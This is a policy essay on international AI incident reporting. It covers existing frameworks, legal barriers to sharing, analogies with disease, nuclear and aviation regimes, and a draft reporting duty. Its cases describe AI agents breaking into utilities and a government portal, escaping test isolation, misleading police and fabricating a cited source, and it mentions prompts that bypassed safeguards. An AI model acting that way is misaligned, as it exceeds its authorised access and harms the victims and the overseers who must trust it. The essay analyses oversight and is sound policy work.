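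In *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, offers countries a common way to describe an incident and leaves each free to decide how to respond. The OECD started with 88 possible items of information, drawn from sources such as incident databases and its portal on product recalls. It cut these to 29, of which seven are mandatory.

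A common format makes it easier for officials to connect related attacks. Suppose two developers each report an attack on a water utility, one to California and the other to Brussels. If both reports record the affected equipment in the same way, an official who sees both can quickly notice that the attacks used the same flaw. But the framework doesn't arrange for the same official to receive both reports.

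The G7 group of large economies also has a reporting framework, which grew out of its Hiroshima AI Process. According to the OECD's *Common Reporting Framework of AI Incidents*, developers take part voluntarily, and the results are meant to make their ways of reducing risk easier to compare. A foreign regulator could use the results to check whether a company has a procedure for notifying victims, but not to learn of an incident in progress, such as a model being inside a hospital's network.

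Axios reported in September 2026 that the US government had announced a channel with China for AI incidents. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test, the Chinese government might mistake this for an attack by the US government, and a prompt explanation through the channel could stop it from retaliating. A third country would get no warning from the channel unless one of the two governments passed it on.

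### How many countries are ready

The November 2026 study by the World Internet Conference tried to measure how prepared 24 countries were for the risks of frontier AI. Researchers in Beijing and Cambridge led the project, and the contributors included people from Chinese AI companies. They used public sources, mainly official ones, to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, then graded it on 22 indicators based on the answers. The top two of five grades counted as "relatively stable arrangements".

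Six of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and seven had them for exchanging risk information across borders and holding joint exercises. Fourteen had them for taking part in international bodies and standards work, which suggests that countries find it easier to discuss AI risk with each other than to set up a way to warn each other.

The grading rules make both low figures hard to interpret. To reach the second-highest grade for incident reporting, a country needed an official channel, a legal duty to report, and a public record of handling a specific AI incident. Its reporting didn't have to cover near misses, even for the highest grade. So the share of countries that exchange near misses may be lower than the 25 per cent.

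To count as stable on the cross-border indicator, a country had to have joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario. With that and one piece of jointly issued guidance, it could qualify without any agreement to share incident information. A country that exchanged warnings every week under a formal agreement would not qualify if it had never joined an exercise.

The study also excluded general cybersecurity rules. China's one-hour deadline for reporting serious network incidents therefore wouldn't count as a duty to report AI incidents unless the rules mentioned AI, although reports made under it might reveal the same attack. Secret arrangements between governments wouldn't count either. The researchers recorded "no" whenever they found no evidence of an arrangement, and they warn that one may still exist.

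The study chose countries partly because enough public information about them was available, and it doesn't extend its results to others. Only Egypt, Ethiopia and India came from the two lower income groups, so the study provides very little evidence about the countries least able to detect an attack by themselves. It counted laws and institutions in place on 31 August 2026, before the US–China announcement and Australia's promise of a reporting law. EU rules counted for France, Germany and Italy, so their results aren't fully independent.

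One of the study's questions is whether a country's computer emergency team belongs to an international network such as FIRST or APCERT, through which these teams already cooperate. A developer that doesn't know whom to call in country C could start with that country's team. OpenAI would have done better to email such a team than a public mailbox for security flaws.

### What stops a report at the border

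Even with the right contact, the sender may have good legal reasons to hesitate, and a developer is most likely to cite trade secrets. Both SB 53 and the AI Act's recital call for officials to take these into account. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the AI Act doesn't distinguish publishing a secret from disclosing it to a regulator with a legal duty to protect it. Publishing a secret may help a competitor copy a system, while disclosing it confidentially limits who can see it.

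The same distinction could work between countries. A's authority could give the developer a few hours to mark anything commercially sensitive, then send the report to C's regulator, which would promise in writing to keep it secret. But C's regulator may then be unable to explain its actions to its own public, and A could do little if C broke the promise.

Classified findings are harder to send, because the agency that classified them usually has to agree before another government can see them. Suppose intelligence officers in A learn from an intercepted message that the attackers plan to hit a second utility. They could write a short unclassified warning that doesn't mention the intercept. C would then have to decide whether to disconnect its pumps, at some expense, on evidence it couldn't check.

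Under US export controls, sending controlled technical data to a foreign national, even by email, can count as an export and may require a licence. Before any incident, governments could agree which report fields a developer may send without a licence, such as dates, affected products and protective advice. Lawyers would need time to settle the list, and the technical details that C's engineers most wanted might still be delayed.

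Personal data is a different problem, because a log may contain the names of users, victims and patients. The Atlantic Council (2026) explains that under EU law, countries outside the EU should protect Europeans' data to substantially the same standard as the EU before they receive it, with extra safeguards for health, genetic and biometric data. A developer can usually remove everything that identifies a person and still describe how an attack works, but C's investigators would then need to make a separate, slower legal request to identify the suspect.

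An open investigation can also be a reason to withhold information. If the police in A are tracing an attacker, a sudden change in C's defences may alert him, and he may destroy evidence. The police could give C whatever it needs to block the attack and withhold only the suspect's identity, with a fixed date for reviewing that decision. They might miss the chance to arrest him, but leaving a water supply exposed to avoid that would be hard to justify.

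Companies may also fear that a warning will be used against them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants expect it to lead to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It recommends that taking part in a sharing forum not accidentally trigger a duty to report. The Forum's members benefit from that advice because they are companies that would have to report, but the concern is reasonable.

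A narrow legal protection would probably be enough. A court could refuse to treat the notice as an admission of fault, while the victim could still use the logs and other evidence behind it. The victim would lose a convenient piece of evidence but would get the warning sooner. Broader immunity would be worse, because a company could then avoid the consequences of poor monitoring just by sending a notice.

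Anonymous reporting can help with near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats reporter anonymity as one of seven basic design choices. But an anonymous report has limited use for a victim, who may need to ask the developer what its model copied or changed.

Developers may also fear that sharing reports with each other will break competition law. Felstead is concerned that they may avoid useful cooperation on safety for fear of an antitrust case, even if that fear is unfounded. In 2024, Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on what was allowed. A published list of permitted exchanges, such as jailbreaks and warnings about attackers, would remove much of the doubt. Regulators would have to watch for misuse, since companies could use the same meetings to agree on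 release dates or divide up customers.

A report can teach attackers how to repeat an attack, so the sender may withhold the method until defenders have fixed the flaw. But without the method, defenders can't easily test whether their fix works. Someone who has the method, such as an allied institute, may have to run that test for them.

### One report and four recipients

The water utility example shows how these remedies work together. The developer in country A has written an incident report about the stopped pumps in country C. Country B, whose institute tested the model, is an ally of A. A fourth country, D, is a rival of A, and its utilities use the same type of controller.

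For each field, the sender can ask whether the recipient could use it to prevent harm, and what else the recipient could do with it. These are reasonable answers for this invented case:

| Field | C's authorities | B's institute | D's authorities | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of controller and advice to disconnect it | At once | At once | At once | When a fix is available |
| Date of the attack and date of discovery | At once | At once | At once | When a fix is available |
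| Name of the utility | They already know it | If C agrees | Only if C publishes it | If C agrees |
| Model and version | At once | At once | When the developer has closed the gap | When the developer has closed the gap |
| Network addresses the attacker used | At once | At once | At once, unless the police object | When the police agree |
| Steps of the attack | Those taken in C's own network | All of them, for named specialists | No | No |
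| Prompts that bypassed the safeguards | No | Yes, to repeat its test | No | No |
| User's name and payment details | Police only | No | No | No |
| What the developer has changed | At once | In full | A short summary | The same summary |

The public column should not include anything withheld from D, because D can read anything the developer publishes. A sender can use this as a quick check for mistakes. If the developer planned to withhold the network addresses from D but print them in a blog post, one of the two decisions would be wrong.

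C gets less than B's institute in two rows, although C is the victim. Its engineers don't need the prompts to protect a pump, and each extra copy makes it more likely that someone else will use them. The engineers need to know every step the attacker took inside their network, or they may restart the pumps with the intruder still there. If C later prosecutes the attacker, its court may have a good reason to ask for the prompts.

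The most debatable entry is the type of controller in D's column. If D is told the type, its hackers will know where to look for a flaw that utilities in A and B may not have fixed yet. But someone is already using the flaw, so secrecy protects less than it did before the attack, and D's utilities could be attacked next. The report to D also leaves out how to exploit the flaw. A should warn its own utilities and B's at the same time as it tells D, so that D has no head start.

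If B's institute had found the flaw in a test and nobody had exploited the flaw, a short delay in telling D would be easier to defend, perhaps the two or three days that utilities in A, B and C needed to disconnect their controllers. The delay should have a fixed end, because D's utilities would remain exposed to anyone who found the flaw independently.

The developer could mark each field with its permitted recipients while writing the report. C's copy could then go out within the hour, without waiting for lawyers to decide what to remove from B's. A report with only the four items on California's form might not be worth sending, though, because the form doesn't require the developer to name the controller.

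## Designing an international duty to report

In the water utility example, the developer could have all four notices ready within an hour, but no international rule would oblige it to send one to country C. In the autumn of 2026, governments and scientists proposed several ways to change this, but they haven't agreed on who should report to whom.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is the proposal with the most political support. Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed it on 21 September. It asks governments for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents" and asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea of such an institution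 the same day, according to *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (WAM, 2026).

The Call sets no deadline for reports and doesn't define a serious incident. Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the Call isn't binding and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. France and ten other countries had endorsed it by late October.

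In a letter on 13 October, scientists asked for a registry of AI incidents. A registry would let researchers compare cases and look for common causes, but it would not warn a victim unless someone also had a duty to read new entries and forward them.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed something more modest on 28 October, at an online meeting of 22 countries and the Commission. Interested countries would run a small pilot. They would start with common incident categories and a list of what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* quotes him as preferring this to "an elaborate new international architecture". Taking part would be voluntary, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*. Wong wanted the pilot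 to include near misses noticed by governments and businesses that use the models, because most safety information now comes from developers.

The main follow-up came on 9 November, when President Macron gathered about 50 participants in Paris and online. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), signatories of the resulting Paris Call promised to strengthen early warning and notification of serious incidents, publish non-sensitive test results in a common repository, and study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed it. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan lists only six states as signatories (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), although Britain, Japan and the US Treasury secretary also took part. Libnanews' *International security of the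 AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's statement has no timetable or penalties.

The proposals gained supporters, including companies, but have not created a duty to report. Even Australia, which signed the first Call and is planning a national law, has so far only accepted a recommendation to consider mandatory notification, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*.

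### Four designs

An international duty could take four basic forms.

| Design | Who is bound | Who could enforce it | What happens if the US or China stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each market demands reports as a condition of sale | Any developer that sells there | The market's regulator, with fines or a sales ban | American and Chinese developers still have to report if they want to sell there |
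| Developers notify any affected state | Developers based or operating in a participating country | Mainly the developer's home country | Developers based there escape the duty unless another participating country can reach them |
| States notify one another | Governments | Other governments, through protest, arbitration or retaliation | The absent government can keep what it knows to itself |
| A shared body receives and redistributes reports | Governments, developers or both, depending on the treaty | The body can ask questions and publish the answers, but its members have to impose any penalty | The body loses its best-informed source and must rely on victims and other regulators |

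A condition of sale is the only one of these options that works well without the participation of the United States or China. The EU already does something similar, since its AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market. But a country that provides 0.2 per cent of a developer's revenue can't credibly threaten to ban its products. Small countries would do better to adopt one set of requirements together, so that a developer that broke the rule in one country would risk losing sales in all of them. The rule would also have to explicitly cover unreleased models, or a developer could argue that other countries have no say over a model it never sold.

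Direct notice from the developer is fastest, but the developer must know which country is affected. That may be unclear when an agent has passed through rented servers in three countries.

Notification between states seems natural for governments that distrust each other, and the United States and China have chosen it. Before their September summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed that the two countries notify each other of incidents that threaten national security, the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua reported. The summit produced an incident channel, but by 17 November the two governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

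The choice of reporting threshold will make a big difference. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one into Australia's Medicare portal would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

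Triolo adds that each government would first need a domestic system that requires companies to report to it. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* argues that neither government has the information the channel needs. No US federal law requires developers to report incidents or dangerous capabilities. China's government has wide powers over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies, and many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to a model.

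A shared body would be most useful to countries with few contacts and little expertise. At the G7 summit in June, Sam Altman suggested an international forum, possibly led by the United States, to set standards for advanced models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*. That board coordinates national financial regulators but can't give them binding orders. A similar forum for AI might keep the United States involved. But an OpenAI executive described the proposed forum as a space for "democratic countries", so it would probably leave out China.

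A combination of these designs looks better than any one of them. Governments of large markets could require developers, as a condition of sale, to notify affected states directly and send a copy to a small shared office. Those governments would penalize developers that failed to report, direct notification would get the information to affected states quickly, and the office would connect related cases.

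### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations bind nearly every country. Each must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of an event that may become an international emergency. Annex 2 has four questions for deciding which events these are:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

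A country that answers yes to any two must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event. A few diseases, such as smallpox, are always notifiable. A government could delay notification by assessing slowly, but under Annex 1 national authorities should assess urgent reports within 48 hours. Under Article 9, WHO can also use reports from other sources. It then asks the country to verify them, and the country must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours.

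The system performed poorly at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. WHO's office in China learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a statement on the city health commission's website. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 and 2 January and received it on 3 January, with no power to compel a faster answer.

The questions would work well for AI because officials can answer them before they know the cause. Article 9 would also help because a shared office could ask a developer about a victim's complaint without first proving it. But doctors outside a government's control can often recognise an outbreak, whereas the proof that a particular model broke into a network may exist only in its developer's logs. The fourth question also shows why countries hesitate to report. A country can lose tourists after reporting an outbreak, just as a developer can lose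 customers after an incident is reported.

### Nuclear accidents

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident dates from September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, which other countries discovered when a Swedish power station detected the fallout. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect safety in another state. The country where the accident happened must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and, either directly or through the agency, the states that may be affected.

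Article 5 lists what to send, including the time and place, the assumed cause, the nature of the release, the weather and the protective measures planned. The country sends what it has and adds the rest later. Each member must also name a contact point, and the agency must keep its own available at all times.

A duty to report is easy to dispute when it depends on the reporting party's own view of whether an event is significant. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106, but no country reported an accident. European scientists later traced the most likely source to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant. Russia denied that the plant was responsible. The amounts reaching Europe were too small to endanger health there, so a government could argue that the release had no safety significance abroad and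 that it did not have to notify anyone.

The convention's most useful parts for AI are its contact points and its rule that a country sends partial information first. Its assumptions about geography fit AI less well, because wind carries fallout to particular neighbours, while a flaw that a model has found in a pump controller matters wherever that controller is installed. Neighbouring countries also have detectors that can reveal an unreported nuclear release, whereas an organisation that finds an intruder in its network often can't tell that it was an AI agent, let alone whose.

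### Aviation

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation covers accidents and *serious incidents*, which are events with a high probability of an accident. The country where one happens must notify, with as little delay as possible, the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and manufactured, and the country where its operator is based. Those countries may send representatives to join the investigation. The investigators should publish a final report, within a year if possible. The report's sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame.

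National schemes collect the smaller near misses. In the United States, pilots and other aviation workers can report confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise someone for an inadvertent violation if they reported it to NASA within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

These schemes fail when the person who saw the problem leaves important details out of the report. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly made the aircraft push its nose down. The crew switched off the system involved and landed safely in Jakarta. According to the Indonesian investigators, the crew's entry in the aircraft's log did not mention the continuous stall warning or the steps they had taken to regain control. The next morning, a different crew took off in the same aircraft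 and it crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

Wong models AI reporting on aviation, which is a good model for learning from near misses. Rules like Annex 13 would also give country C, where the pumps stopped, a claim to investigate with help from the developer's country. But air crash investigators usually have wreckage and a flight recorder, while C would have to ask the developer for the equivalent, its logs. This is another reason to require developers to preserve them.

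### Four objections

In his speech to the UN General Assembly, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator at the Security Council and urged countries to build their own expertise and share best practices. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports Kratsios's remarks and Anthropic chief Dario Amodei's call for international incident reporting.

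The American position has serious arguments in its favor. A world body would give countries that build no frontier models a say over those that do. It would collect descriptions of unfixed flaws and laboratories' security in one place, where hostile members could read them and spies could try to steal them. It could also take years to agree on rules for technology that changes every few months.

These are good reasons not to create a global licensing authority, but much weaker reasons not to tell Australia that someone else's model has copied its passwords. Such a notice doesn't require a regulator and can leave out how the model got in. The Trump administration itself proposed to China that the two countries notify each other, so it evidently doesn't object to every international arrangement for reporting incidents. But according to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US national security official,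 thinks the summit's limited results may already be close to the most that relations with China allow.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, believes the AI Act is enough. In favour of this view, the Act is already binding, applies to foreign developers and carries large fines, while a treaty might impose weaker duties than Europe has now.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents assumes a single system and a single event. The guidance would fit badly if several companies' agents together caused a blackout and none of them had failed alone. This only partly answers Virkkunen, because the guidance covers the Act's rules for high-risk systems, not its rules for frontier models. A more direct reply is that the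 Act protects people in the EU, so it didn't clearly require OpenAI to tell anyone when its model broke into a portal in Australia.

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, argues that the incidents were engineering failures, and much of the evidence supports this view. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test environment that failed to isolate them, and Anthropic's instructions to the model that misled the Philadelphia police had not ruled out sending forms. Better isolation and clearer instructions are ordinary fixes, and a treaty that treated every such fault as a machine rebellion would waste effort and frighten people.

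But aviation reporting exists to deal with engineering failures. If a developer reports that its isolation failed because of a common configuration mistake, its competitors can check for the same mistake that day. The victim also has to change its passwords whether the cause was a configuration mistake or malicious intent. LeCun's argument is therefore stronger against drastic controls on AI than against a duty to report.

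The fourth objection is that regulators would receive more reports than they could handle. Suppose ten developers each have 80 unsanctioned actions a week, the number estimated earlier for a laboratory that makes 1,000 test runs. If each of the resulting 800 reports a week takes two hours to read and follow up, the office needs 40 full-time officials to handle them. An urgent case may also wait behind hundreds of trivial ones.

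An office could avoid this by requiring immediate notice only when someone outside the company can act on it. If that were true of one case in 50, the office would get 16 urgent notices a week. The other 784 could go in a monthly table with standard categories. Clear definitions would also help with the volume. Elham Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at NIST, wants standard definitions, and wants incident reports to contain technical facts that help with decisions, according to Business Standard's *Global coordination, clear standards key as AI scales* (2026).

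### Finding missing and false reports

A developer that hides an incident saves itself embarrassment, so someone has to be able to discover that a report is missing. Victims' reports provide one check. Suppose that in a year developers report 40 incidents to the shared office and victims report 30, and that 20 are on both lists. The office then knows of 50 different incidents. Developers reported 20 of the victims' 30, or two thirds. If they also reported two thirds of all incidents, the true total is

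40 × 30 / 20 = 60,

so about ten are missing from both lists. Ecologists estimate animal populations in this way. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Conspicuous incidents will probably appear on both, so the real number missing would be higher than ten.

Victims' reports can also be mistaken or malicious. A competitor might invent an intrusion, or a government might blame a foreign model for its own poor security. Before it publishes an accusation, the office should ask both sides for time-stamped logs and check that they match.

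Audits can find incidents that no victim noticed, but reading runs at random works only for common problems. If one run in 200 contains an unreported incident, an auditor who reads 600 has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one run in 100,000 does, the auditor would need to read about 300,000 for the same chance. Auditors should therefore start with the runs in which an agent touched a decoy, used an unexpected password or contacted an outside address.

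This is only possible if the logs still exist and nobody has edited them. A developer could send the shared office a hash of each day's log file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The office would learn nothing about the contents, but an auditor could later use the hash to check that the file was the original. The method can't reveal an event that the software never recorded.

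Employees may know about those events. The governments behind the Paris Call plan secure, confidential channels through which whistleblowers can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. An international channel would need to protect an employee in one country who reports to an office in another, including from lawsuits for breaking a confidentiality agreement. The office should treat a tip as a reason to request particular logs, not as proof.

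The fine for hiding an incident, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, has to exceed what a company would lose by reporting it. If an honest report would cost a company $10 million in lost business and the chance of getting caught is 20 per cent, the fine has to be above $50 million. If whistleblowers and audits raise the chance to 50 per cent, a fine above $20 million is enough. In this example, the American state laws' maximum of $1 million for a first fine is far too low, but the EU's maximum for a large developer would be enough.

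Developers have less to lose by reporting honestly if the law protects those that report promptly. Sensible limits on that protection could be modelled on the confidential American aviation reporting scheme. A developer that reports an accidental breach on time could avoid a fine for that breach, but it would get no protection if it had concealed earlier breaches, ignored a known fault or left something important out of its report. The victim could still claim compensation.

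### A draft duty

The following draft borrows its questions from the health regulations and its first notice from the nuclear convention.

**Trigger.** The developer answers four questions.

1. *Severity*: Did the model cause serious harm, enter a non-public system without permission, or cross a registered capability threshold?
2. *Surprise*: Did it exceed its limits, or show an ability that the developer did not expect?
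3. *Reach*: Could it affect people or systems in another country?
4. *Remedy*: Could someone there reduce the harm by acting now?

A notice is due if the answers to the third question and at least two of the others are yes. The theft of a frontier model's weights always requires a notice.

The developer must report an incident within 24 hours of reasonably suspecting it, and a test result within seven days of getting it. If an agent run had access to an outside network, the developer must also check that run for incidents within seven days, so that the developer can't put off the 24-hour deadline by not looking.

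**Recipients.** The developer sends the notice to the affected organisation, the contact point of each affected state and the shared office, with a copy to its home government. It keeps trying until an official confirms that someone has read the notice.

**Minimum contents.** The first notice states when the event happened and when the developer discovered it, which model was involved, which systems or products are at risk, what the recipient should do now, what the developer hasn't ruled out, and whom to call at any hour. A later report explains the cause and the fix.

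Since September, OpenAI has voluntarily promised to disclose some misbehaviour by its models even when it harmed no one, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (2026). That is a broader trigger than the draft's. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports a target of six business days for simple cases and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, in which the company might need to notify somebody outside, have no fixed timetable, whereas the draft gives them the shortest deadline.

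### Testing the draft

The capability result comes from the invented water utility example. A model took control of the pumps in 5 of 20 simulated utilities (25 per cent), and the registered threshold was "more than 25 per cent". The incident is the Medicare breach.

| | Water utility test | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | No, the score was just below the threshold | Yes, the model entered non-public parts of a government system |
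| Surprise | No, the developer had suspected the ability and planned a test for it | Yes |
| Reach | Yes, other countries use the controllers | Yes |
| Remedy | Yes, utilities can disconnect the controllers | Yes, the agency can change its passwords |
| Is a notice due? | No | Yes |

The draft gets the first case wrong. Three types of controller are vulnerable and their owners could protect them, but nobody outside would hear about it because the model passed five tasks instead of six. The severity question should also count a test in which a model defeats a product that runs an essential service, such as water, power or a hospital. Without the limit to essential services, developers would have to send a notice for nearly every software flaw their models find, and the ordinary reporting process handles most of those well enough.

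With that change, the answers on severity and remedy are both yes, so a notice is due. The recipient list omits the controllers' manufacturers, who can write the fix. They should receive the notice on the first day, and the affected states by the end of the week. If the developer got its score on 10 March, the utilities would have the three names by 17 March, 11 days before the release on 28 March.

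In the Medicare case, OpenAI recorded the breach on 11 August. The 24-hour deadline would have required a notice by 12 August, 28 days before the actual one. If the seven-day check had caught the breach, Services Australia would have heard by 26 June, 75 days before the actual notice. That may be optimistic. OpenAI's later review covered billions of runs, so the check would have to be almost entirely automatic, and it might have missed an agent that appeared to be doing research. Either notice would also have been better than OpenAI's email, which said the company had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. That proved wrong. Under the draft, OpenAI would have had to state whether it had ruled out such access, and Services Australia could have changed the passwords as a precaution.

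The draft also needs to handle small incidents. In one case OpenAI disclosed in September, a model put a document online and then cited it as a source. If the document had been on a foreign server, the case would have met the tests for surprise and reach, but it would still go into the monthly table because it did no serious harm and nobody abroad needed to do anything.

OpenAI would have to comply even if the United States stayed out, provided that the EU, Australia or another large market made the duty a condition of sale and extended it to unreleased models. It would be harder to deal with an order from Washington forbidding a developer to send a notice. The minimum contents of a notice leave out the technical details most likely to need an export licence, but a government determined to keep an incident secret could forbid sending even that minimum. The developer would then have to break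 either the American order or the other market's law. The participating countries could at least require the developer to tell the shared office that it is withholding a notice, if the order allows it.
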